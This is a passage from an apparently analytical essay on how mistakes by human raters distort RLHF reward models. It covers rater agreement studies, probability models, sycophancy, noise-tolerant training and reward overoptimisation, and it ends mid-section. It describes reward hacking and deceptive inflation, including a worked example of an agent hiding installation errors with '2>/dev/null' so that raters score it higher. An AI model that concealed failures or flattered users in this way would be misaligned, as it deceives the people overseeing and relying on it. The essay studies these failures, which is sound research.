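The agreement rate between two raters limits how accurate they can be on average. If one answer in a pair really is better and the raters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. At 73% agreement, they disagree on 27 pairs in 100, so they give at least 27 wrong verdicts between them, an average of 13.5 each. Their average accuracy therefore cannot exceed 86.5%.

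The same agreement could occur with an average accuracy as low as 13.5%, if both raters were wrong on every pair where they agreed. If the raters made mistakes independently of each other, 73% agreement would correspond to an accuracy of about 84%, close to the ceiling. But the errors that concern OpenAI are unlikely to be independent, because confident wording and missing knowledge affect many raters in the same direction.

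Bai and colleagues' crowd workers made such an error, often preferring answers containing web addresses that did not work. The researchers had told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Clicking the links would have shown that they were broken, but raters may not have time for many such checks. In *HREF* (2024), an instruction-following benchmark, people with university degrees spent about three minutes on each judgement, while clinicians spent 29 minutes on each medical question in Recchia and colleagues' tests.

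Bringing in new raters tests whether a preference is widely shared, not whether it is correct. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6%. Most of what the models learned was therefore common to all the groups, but it could include mistakes the groups shared. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it.

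### Ratings of successive models

Following one pipeline as its model improves tests OpenAI's claim more closely than comparing companies does. The best public record of such a pipeline is for Meta's Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes more than 1.4 million comparisons, which Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked how strongly they preferred their choice, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. As Meta trained better versions, it used them to write the answers for later batches.

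The share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly different rose sharply over the batches, while the share marked as significantly different fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to raters increasingly choosing between "two equally high-quality responses". They may well be right, but raters will also call two polished answers equal if they overlook a flaw in one of them.

Any of several other changes over the same period could have made the comparisons harder, even if the model had stayed the same. Meta had told raters to begin with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. The average answer grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, and the average example, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 to 1,008. New raters also joined as the batches got bigger.

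On Meta's helpfulness test set, the reward model predicted the rater's choice 80.7% of the time when the rater had marked it "significantly better", but only 54.7% of the time for the weakest preferences. We would expect accuracy close to 50% if the answers were equally good, but also if raters were guessing because they could not see the difference, so we cannot use reward-model accuracy to determine which explanation is right.

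Bai and colleagues found a similar decline with Anthropic's models. Their reward model became less accurate as they raised the minimum score that both answers in a pair had to exceed. They attributed this to three effects, which their result does not separate: good answers may be harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers have closer scores than two random ones. Accuracy here means predicting which answer a crowd worker chose, so the result does not show whether those choices were correct. Their data also cannot show whether close calls became more common, because they left out every comparison with the weakest level of preference.

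Raters also disagree about good answers within a single dataset, where new raters and a changing model cannot be the cause. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of Korean raters used a detailed rubric and a reference answer to score answers from 1 to 5. They gave identical scores only 52.2% of the time. Agreement was highest on the worst answers and fell steadily towards the best. People apparently find it easier to agree that an answer is bad than on how good a decent answer is, though their disagreement does not show that the raters overlooked anything.

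To tell whether raters judged two answers to be close because they were equally good or because the raters missed an error, a developer would need experts to re-examine such pairs from early and late batches. If a larger share of the late pairs had one right answer and one wrong one, raters would be missing more errors. If both answers were correct more often, Touvron and colleagues' explanation would hold.

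Even this check would miss the most damaging mistakes. A rater who prefers the tidy but unsafe function in the "/safedir" example may well mark it "significantly better". The mistake is then counted among the confident choices, which developers trust most. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its next generation of models on the pairs that raters had marked "better" or "significantly better" and discarded those with similar answers. This filtering removes many guesses but keeps the mistakes raters were confident about.

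### Disagreement among psychiatrists

Agreement can also be low when every rater is careful and well informed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers to invented mental-health messages, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2. After a 90-minute session to practise and discuss the scales, they separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm.

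Jafari and colleagues measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the answers rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight factors, all poor by the standard they used, which counts anything below 0.40 as poor. Raters had some of their largest disagreements over answers about suicidal thoughts and hallucinations, where ratings lay about 0.60 points from the raters' average, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

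The lowest agreement was on whether an answer made the limits of an AI system clear. Krippendorff's alpha was −0.203, which is worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. According to the interviews, the stricter psychiatrist gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

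On this factor, the raters clearly disagreed because their professional views differ. Both noticed the same feature of the answers but applied different rules to it. Paying for more time would not have made them agree, and averaging their scores of 4 and 2 gives a 3 that neither would defend.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement as a whole reflects different clinical philosophies: one psychiatrist prioritized avoiding harm, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. The evidence for this is weaker on the other factors. There were only three raters, each with a different outlook, and they explained their approach after rating. The paper also defines 5 on the harm scales as the best score in one place and the most harmful in another, so the strict rater's high harm scores are hard to interpret. Without known correct answers, nobody can rule out that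 a psychiatrist sometimes overlooked a dangerous phrase.

Agreement may be low partly because the answers are alike. If real differences between answers have a variance of 1 and differences between raters add 0.5, the intraclass correlation is 1/1.5, or 0.67. If newer models write more uniform answers and the first variance shrinks to 0.2, the correlation falls to 0.29 even though the raters are just as careful. Falling reliability across generations of models would therefore not prove that raters had become worse at spotting errors. In this study, average disagreement across all factors was about as high for GPT-5 as for Llama 3.2, which gives no sign that disagreement is linked to capability.

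Experts may agree more when they describe an answer than when they grade it. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how much emotional-support replies soothed, reframed or endorsed. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsing, all with wide margins of error.

### Answers that reflect no stable preference

The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study held firm views that conflicted, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many raters have no firm view. They draw on sixty years of survey research, which found that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, or make up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. Their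 concern is questions of value, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

Researchers looked for people who had rated the same answer more than once in PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot answers. In 44 cases, a person had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Of these 44 inconsistent cases, the researchers attributed 25 to having no real preference and 14 to preferences made up on the spot. They based this classification partly on the content of the answers, treating a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about.

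A second dataset, PluriHarms, asks people to rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

The less consistent half of the raters was also more lenient, scoring prompts about 13 points lower for harmfulness than the more consistent half did. When the team removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Adding more raters would not cancel out this leniency.

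Part of the link may come from the scale, because a rater who gives nearly everything a high harm score has little room to be inconsistent. The changed verdicts are not necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model. Both datasets consist of scores rather than choices between two answers.

A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that choices between answers are unstable too. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons of personalised answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had first called one answer only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). If people disagree with themselves this often, the same instability must cause some of the disagreement between raters. However, changes of mind about close calls mostly add random error, while OpenAI's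 argument depends on systematic error.

### Auditing comparisons without an answer key

One way to audit a dataset is to collect more judgments on the same pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single rater. If raters had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, and every pair had been equally hard, the majority would have matched 81% of the time. The shortfall suggests that raters tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, and adding votes cannot remove errors that most raters make.

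Discarding contested data does not always improve a reward model. When Stiennon and colleagues filtered out less reliable labels, reward-model accuracy generally fell, and dropping the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not help. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) suggests that contested pairs may be worth keeping because selecting for agreement could leave only comparisons that teach a model superficial things.

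Newer methods use the pattern of votes to estimate how reliable each rater is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the better answer in each pair from the votes, giving more weight to reliable raters. It re-estimates each rater's reliability from how often that rater chose the estimated better answer, and repeats both steps. Training then gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

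This method works if mistakes are scattered, but shared mistakes can make it underestimate the best rater's reliability. In a simplified case, three raters each start with an estimated reliability of 80%. Two overlook a flaw and choose the flawed answer, while the third notices it. The method gives the flawed answer an 80% chance of being better. If every pair in the dataset has the same pattern, the next step cuts the careful rater's estimated reliability to 20% and raises the flawed answer's chance to 98%. Real data would be more mixed, but the method cannot distinguish a rater who notices more than the others from one who is careless.

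The problem is harder still when users supply the comparisons, as when ChatGPT asks which of two replies is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, note that users know more than paid raters about their own questions, but that a company cannot make them repeat a judgement or give them test questions. They propose showing answers from a stronger and a weaker model and inferring how attentive a user is from how often they pick the stronger model's answer. If careful judges prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who picks it 60% of the time gets an attentiveness of 0.5, halfway between a coin toss and a careful judge. However, a user who rejects the stronger model's answers because of subtle errors would look inattentive.

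Developers who use paid raters can mix in comparisons whose right answers they already know, which Cai and Li call "golden questions". These would measure how often raters miss errors, which agreement cannot, but only for the kinds of error that somebody had already found. To test OpenAI's claim, the questions would have to include newly discovered errors from each successive model.

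## How missed errors distort a reward model

The damage from a missed error depends on how raters choose between the answers after missing it. If they choose at random, the reward model still learns to prefer the sound answer, but more weakly. But if they lean towards the flawed answer, the reward model can learn to prefer the flaw. A small probability model, with invented numbers, illustrates when the preference reverses.

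### A model of one comparison

Suppose a rater compares a sound answer with a flawed one. With probability d the rater spots the flaw and picks the sound answer. Otherwise the rater misses the flaw, and then picks the flawed answer with probability q. This gives

P(sound answer wins) = d + (1 − d)(1 − q)

which simplifies to 1 − q(1 − d). In the "/safedir" example, d is the share of raters who notice the hole in answer A, and q is the share of the others who pick A for its tidy comments.

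With enough comparisons, a Bradley–Terry reward model matches this probability by setting the gap between the two scores to the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)).

| Raters spot the flaw (d) | Raters who miss it pick the flawed answer (q) | Sound answer wins | Learned score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 20% | 50% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 80% | 70% | 86% | 1.82 |
| 20% | 70% | **44%** | **−0.24** |

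The sound answer's share would be even lower if raters sometimes objected to it by mistake, or spotted a flaw in the other answer without letting it decide their choice. The model excludes both possibilities, but the experts in the *EduPanel* test did raise false alarms, and they often left a rating unchanged when the verdict behind it was wrong.

### When raters who miss the flaw choose at random

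With q at 50%, the sound answer wins with probability 1/2 + d/2. It keeps an advantage as long as raters spot some of the flaws, but a smaller advantage is harder to distinguish from chance. If raters chose at random, the share of wins in n comparisons would have a standard error of 0.5/√n. The sound answer's lead of d/2 is twice that when n = 4/d², which is about 6 comparisons if raters spot 80% of flaws and 100 if they spot 20%.

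A developer can pay for more comparisons to settle which answer is better, but the gap between the two scores will stay at 0.41 instead of 2.20 however many the developer buys. If the same raters' liking for a friendly tone adds 0.5 to an answer's score, a friendly wrong answer will score higher than a curt right one. Christiano and colleagues assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which corrects for this kind of shrinkage if the assumed rate is right.

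### When they lean towards the flawed answer

In the last row of the table, 70% of the raters who miss the flaw pick the flawed answer. The sound answer then wins only 44% of comparisons, and the reward model gives the flawed one the higher score.

More data makes this worse. After 100 comparisons the standard error is about five percentage points, so a result of 44% could easily be chance. After 10,000 it is half a point, so the same result is strong evidence for the wrong preference. Asking more people about each pair has a similar effect. A majority of nine independent raters picks the sound answer 73% of the time if each rater picks it 60% of the time, but only 36% of the time if each picks it 44% of the time.

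Setting the probability of a win to one half gives the detection rate at which the two answers tie:

d = (q − 0.5) / q

The break-even point is about 17% when q is 60%, 29% when q is 70%, and 44% when q is 90%. If every rater who missed the flaw picked the flawed answer, it would be 50%. So in this model, a flawed answer can't win on average if raters spot the flaw more than half the time, however strong the bias.

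Real detection rates can be low enough for this to matter. In Saunders and colleagues' experiment, unaided raters found 27% of planted flaws, and raters with a critic found 45%. If those rates held in comparisons, a flawed answer would win if more than 68% of the raters who missed the flaw preferred it. If raters had the critic, the flawed answer would need more than 91%. The rates may not carry over, because seeing a sound answer next to a flawed one can draw raters' attention to where the two differ.

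So far the flawed answer has always been the more polished one. In real data the sound answer will sometimes be more polished, which can hide raters' bias toward polish without removing it. Suppose the flawed answer is more polished in half the pairs and the sound answer is more polished in the other half. Raters spot 20% of flaws, and 70% of those who miss the flaw pick the polished answer. The sound answer wins 44% of the first group and 76% of the second, or 60% overall. It would also win 60% if raters who missed the flaw chose at random, so a developer who checked only the overall result would not detect the bias.

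The reward model still learns the bias, because it can see which answers are polished. If it gives a fixed number of points for each quality, these are the values that fit the comparisons:

| Raters spot the flaw | Points for being sound | Points for polish |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.28 | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.46 | 0.70 |

A plain right answer easily outscores a polished wrong one when raters spot most flaws, but the polished wrong answer scores higher when they spot few. The raters' preference for polish is the same in both rows. It affects the scores more in the second row because fewer raters have seen a flaw that would override it.

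### Fewer errors but less reliable comparisons

Comparisons can get worse while answers improve. If a model gets a share e of its answers wrong and raters detect a share d of those errors, the share of all answers that contain an undetected error is e(1 − d). Suppose an older model gets 30% of its answers wrong and raters spot 80% of the errors, while a newer model gets 5% wrong and raters spot 20%. Undetected errors fall from 6% of answers to 4%.

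A comparison can teach the reward model to prefer sound answers only if exactly one of the two answers is flawed. If errors in the two answers are independent, the share of such pairs is 2e(1 − e). With q at 70%, the comparisons change as follows:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an undetected error | 6% | 4% |
| Pairs with one sound and one flawed answer | 42% | 9.5% |
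| Flawed answer wins such a pair | 14% | **56%** |
| Comparisons in which a flaw beats a sound answer | 5.9% | 5.3% |

The last row barely changes, so the dataset contains about as many misleading labels as before. But the older model produced many pairs in which raters correctly rejected a flawed answer, and the newer model produces few. In most of the pairs that bear on correctness, raters now prefer the wrong answer. Keeping the older comparisons in the training data may not help, because they cover errors that were easier to see.

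The result depends on the assumed fall in detection from 80% to 20%. If detection fell only to 60%, the flawed answer would win 28% of the mixed pairs and the reward model would still learn the right preference.

### Raters who see only part of the work

In the detection model, raters' bias towards the flawed answer is an assumed number. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives it from what raters can and cannot see. For example, an AI agent that installs software may run dozens of commands while the rater reads only a log, so the rater has to guess what happened wherever the log is incomplete.

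Lang and colleagues assume that raters weigh the possible explanations of what they see and prefer the record with the higher expected value. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the raters had seen everything, so even with unlimited comparisons it learns the value raters expect based on the record, not the value of what the agent did.

The gap between the two can cause two kinds of failure. Both definitions compare the policy that RLHF selects with the policy that is truly best:

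- In *deceptive inflation*, the selected policy looks better to raters than the best policy does, and raters overestimate it more.
- In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the selected policy less, but it is worse than the best policy. The agent gives up real value to make its good work visible.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. Suppose the same events always produce the same record, and RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best over one that is. Lang and colleagues prove that the selected policy must then show at least one of these failures. They extend the result to direct preference optimisation.

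In one example, an agent has to install the driver for an Nvidia graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on the card. Installing only the driver is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If CUDA fails and the log shows the error, the outcome is worth −4. The agent can also suppress error messages by adding `2>/dev/null` to the command. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the rater dislikes concealment, but it produces exactly the same log as installing the driver and stopping.

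Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks the agent is as likely to have hidden a failure as to have never tried the installation. The rater therefore values such a log at the average of −5 and 1, which is −2.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | **3.5** | 3.5 |
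| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | **4.5** |

Hiding errors looks best because it replaces a visible failure worth −4 with silence worth −2. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, a case of deceptive inflation, even though logging them is actually better.

A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive. Once the rater believes that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure, silence is worth less than an admitted error, and RLHF selects honest logging. But suspicion can also make a good policy look bad. Suppose CUDA works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure:

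| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | **1** | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The agent's best choice now is to stop, but that leaves the log empty, and raters may suspect a hidden error. RLHF instead favors attempting an installation that will probably fail, because the logged error proves that the agent is hiding nothing, a failure called overjustification. Developers who tell raters to be more suspicious may therefore discourage agents from hiding errors but cause overjustification.

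The gap would close if raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. A rater who knew that the agent always tried CUDA and hid errors would read every silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues call this unrealistic. A developer could also estimate what raters believe and build those beliefs into the reward model. The team tried this with simulated raters in four small test cases where standard RLHF had selected a wrong policy. The adjusted version selected the best policy in three of them, though the team attributes one of those successes to luck.

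In the first case above, where CUDA works half the time, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. No one can tell from raters' choices how they value a successful installation with suppressed errors and one without. A reward model can therefore fit every choice perfectly and still place a high value on suppressing errors, and more comparisons from the same logs would not rule that model out.

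Raters can read every line of the code in the "/safedir" example, but one who doesn't know how `startswith()` works has to guess whether the code is safe, much like a rater reading a log with no error messages. Lang and colleagues mention raters who don't fully understand what they see, but their examples concern missing information. They acknowledge that real people don't calculate an expected value over every possible course of events, and they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their model.

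### When comparisons favour agreement

Raters may also prefer a wrong answer because it agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this preference is strong enough to make a trained model more sycophantic.

They consider a prompt that expresses a false belief and sort the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. A little training against the reward model makes agreement more common if the agreeing answers score higher on average. Under heavier training, the highest scores in each group matter more than the averages.

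To trace the scores back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues look only at pairs with one agreeing answer and one that doesn't agree, because only these comparisons can create a gap between the two groups. They take the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each pair, then average over the pairs, weighting answers by how often the starting model gives them. If the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choices, the reward model scores agreement higher on average exactly when this average is above zero. If the formula fits only approximately, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the size of the errors.

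In the detection model, suppose the flawed answer is the one that agrees with the user. If raters spot 20% of flaws and pick the flawed answer in 70% of the cases they miss, it wins 56% of the time. The log-odds are positive (0.24), so training makes the language model more sycophantic. If raters spot 80% of flaws, the log-odds are negative (−1.82) and training makes it less sycophantic.

A few corrections that almost every rater recognises as better can keep the reward model from favouring agreement on a prompt, even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, yet its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, because the large negative value for the tenth correction outweighs the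 small positive values for the other nine.

Balancing the dataset between opposing opinions does not remove the bias toward agreement. Raters may reward responses that agree with the user, whichever view the user holds. The reward model then learns to score such responses higher, even though the data favour neither side.

The size of the shift also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If that frequency is p, the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a model that agrees half the time and about 0.02 for one that agrees 2% of the time. So for the same difference in scores, light training changes a model much less if it already corrects the user reliably. This weakens OpenAI's concern when a more capable model is highly confident in the correct answer.

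Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions with known answers and added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, agreement with the mistake rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

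The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, so the bias towards agreement is common but affects only a minority of prompts. The experiment measured scores, not the raters' choices behind them, so some of the misplaced scores may come from reward models that predict their raters badly, which better training could fix. The answers came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, and a model answering freely might write answers that differ less.

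The paper suggests that raters might favour agreement because they find a supportive answer kinder or because they share the user's false belief. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and do not test it. Meta's raters for Llama 2-Chat judged answers to their own prompts, as do ChatGPT users when they choose between two replies to their question.

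Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty when an answer agrees with a false belief. To apply the penalty, the developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false. When raters share a misconception, the developer can't learn from their comparisons that it is false.

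### What noise-tolerant training can guarantee

Researchers have developed several methods for training on preference data that contain mistakes. These methods have guarantees that depend on assumptions about how the mistakes arise, and missed errors may not satisfy those assumptions.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse a family of methods that includes direct preference optimisation. The main version of their result assumes that each recorded preference has the same probability of being reversed, independently of the others. They prove that the trained model's error rate on new examples stays close to zero for reversal rates up to just below 50%, provided that the two kinds of example are far enough apart in the model's internal representation and there are enough of them. At 50%, the labels contain no information and the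 model does no better than chance.

The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the reversal rate. When raters who miss a flaw choose at random, the reversal rate is (1 − d)/2, so 1 − 2ε equals d and the formula becomes 1/d², which matches the detection model. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset, are noise. If all of that noise were random, a developer would need about four times as many comparisons as with perfect labels.

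Im and Li tested the theory by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on statements that do or do not express a given attitude, with up to half of the labels reversed. As more labels were reversed, accuracy fell sooner for an attitude whose positive and negative examples had similar representations in the model than for one whose examples had very different representations. Subtle errors are likely to resemble the first case. The two "/safedir" functions do almost the same thing, and a model that represents them as nearly identical would need far more data to learn which is better, even if the labeling mistakes were random.

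The larger obstacle is the assumption that reversal rates stay below 50%. In the last row of the detection table, raters reverse 56% of the preferences. The average over a whole dataset can hide this. If 5% of pairs have a 56% reversal rate and the rest have 10%, the average is about 12%, which looks safe. Im and Li expect their theorem to apply to the average when reversal rates differ between examples, though they note that a worst-case arrangement of mistakes would raise the error bound. A low average guarantees little about the 5% if those pairs share a feature the model can recognise, such as a confident tone.

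Methods that compare raters with each other make a different assumption. The reliability weighting of Huang and colleagues describes each rater by a table of probabilities, such as how often the rater votes for answer A, answer B or a tie when A is truly better. This covers some systematic errors, such as a habit of calling ties or picking whichever answer comes first, but not a preference for polished answers, because the table records only the label of the chosen answer and none of its qualities.

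The method also assumes that raters' votes are independent given the true preference. Suppose five raters, each thought to be right 80% of the time, all choose the same answer. If their mistakes are independent and either answer was initially equally likely to be better, the odds that they are right are 1,024 to one. If all five relied on the same misleading cue, their votes provide no more evidence than one vote, and the odds are four to one. The method gives the unanimous pair the most weight in training in both cases, while a pair on which reliable raters split evenly gets at least half as much weight.

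Huang and colleagues can guarantee that each round of their estimation fits the recorded votes at least as well as the last, until the estimates converge. This does not guarantee that the estimates get closer to the correct answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues set out three conditions under which disagreement is mostly random and combining judgements recovers the underlying preference. Raters must share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views, and answer through an interface that doesn't distort those views. These conditions exclude many of the unstable answers found in preference data, but not missed errors. A rater who understands the task and prefers the tidy "/safedir" function every time would meet all three conditions and pass any test of consistency.

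Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer could capture information that a simple choice leaves out. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Earlier methods fixed the score difference each label represented, but this method learns the boundaries between labels from the data. On comparisons held back from training, its predictions were within one level of the rater's label about 85% of the time.

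Recording how strongly raters prefer an answer could help if those who spot a flaw feel strongly about it and the others do not. In the earlier case, the sound answer wins only 44% of comparisons. Suppose "significantly better" counts as three points and "slightly better" as one. If the 20% who spot the flaw call the sound answer significantly better, and everyone else expresses only a slight preference, the sound answer leads by an average of 0.28 points. A reward model that takes account of strength could then favour it, even though most raters chose the other one. But if the raters who missed the flaw are just as emphatic, the flawed answer leads by 0.36 points.

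## What happens when a model is optimised against a flawed reward

A reward model can rank nearly every pair of answers correctly and still lead a policy to wrong answers. Optimisation favours the answers with the highest scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model overrates them. The harder a developer optimises for a high score, the more of these overrated answers the policy gives. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

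### Choosing the best of several answers

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

In an invented example, 60% of a model's answers are right, and the reward model gives them a score of 1. Another 39% are obviously wrong and score 0. The remaining 1% are wrong but polished, like the unsafe function in the "/safedir" example, and score 2.

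| Answers sampled (n) | Chosen answer is right | Chosen answer is a polished error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% | 0.62 |
| 4 | **94%** | 4% | 1.02 |
| 16 | 85% | 15% | 1.15 |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 1.47 |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | **1.92** |

The first few extra answers help because they make it likely that at least one is right. Beyond about five, almost every batch contains a right answer, and a larger batch mainly adds chances for a polished wrong answer. The average score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the score would think the results were steadily improving.

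A standard test of this reward model would not reveal the problem. Given one right and one wrong answer from the starting model, the reward model scores the right one higher 97.5% of the time, because only one wrong answer in 40 is polished.

### When a proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

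"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans three rooms of equal value. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable. One that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth twice as much.

Skalse and colleagues prove that unhackable proxies are very rare when policies can behave randomly, as language models do. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which restates the theorem, a proxy is unhackable across all such policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats them all as equally good.

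Even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can fail this test. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that gives the worst answer half the time and the best answer half the time averages 1.5 on both measures. Switching to a policy that always gives the middle answer raises the proxy reward to 2 but lowers the true reward to 1. To pass, the proxy would also have to get the relative sizes of the gaps between answers right.

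Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist when only a finite set of policies is considered. But RLHF adjusts probabilities continuously, so its possible policies don't form a finite set. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't rule out reward hacking either.

The theorem proves that a harmful step exists, not that training will take it or that the loss will be large. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative for this reason. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. It counts optimisation as reward hacking only if the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. In the best-of-n example, choosing from 16 answers would not count, since 85% of the chosen answers are right compared with 60% at the start, but choosing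 from 64 would.

### Gao and colleagues' experiment

To find out how far they can optimise a policy before the true reward falls, researchers need to measure the true reward many times along the way. This would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the true reward.

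The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the better answer. The team set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

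The gold score generally rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple curves fitted the gold score well. Both are functions of d, the distance from the starting policy, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The constant a describes the initial gain in gold score, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces that score.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
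|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

A best-of-n policy therefore loses its whole gain at twice the peak distance, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of answers and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.25 for b, the curve looks like this:

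| Distance (d) | KL divergence | Answers sampled | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | **1.00** |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Few developers would sample 22,000 answers to a question, so compute alone limits how far best-of-n can overoptimise. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced. It also uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.2, its gold score peaks at 1.48, at a distance of 7.4 (a KL divergence of about 55).

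Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data from up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted results well when they tested it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has a known fault near the starting policy, where its slope would be infinite.

### Why the gold score falls

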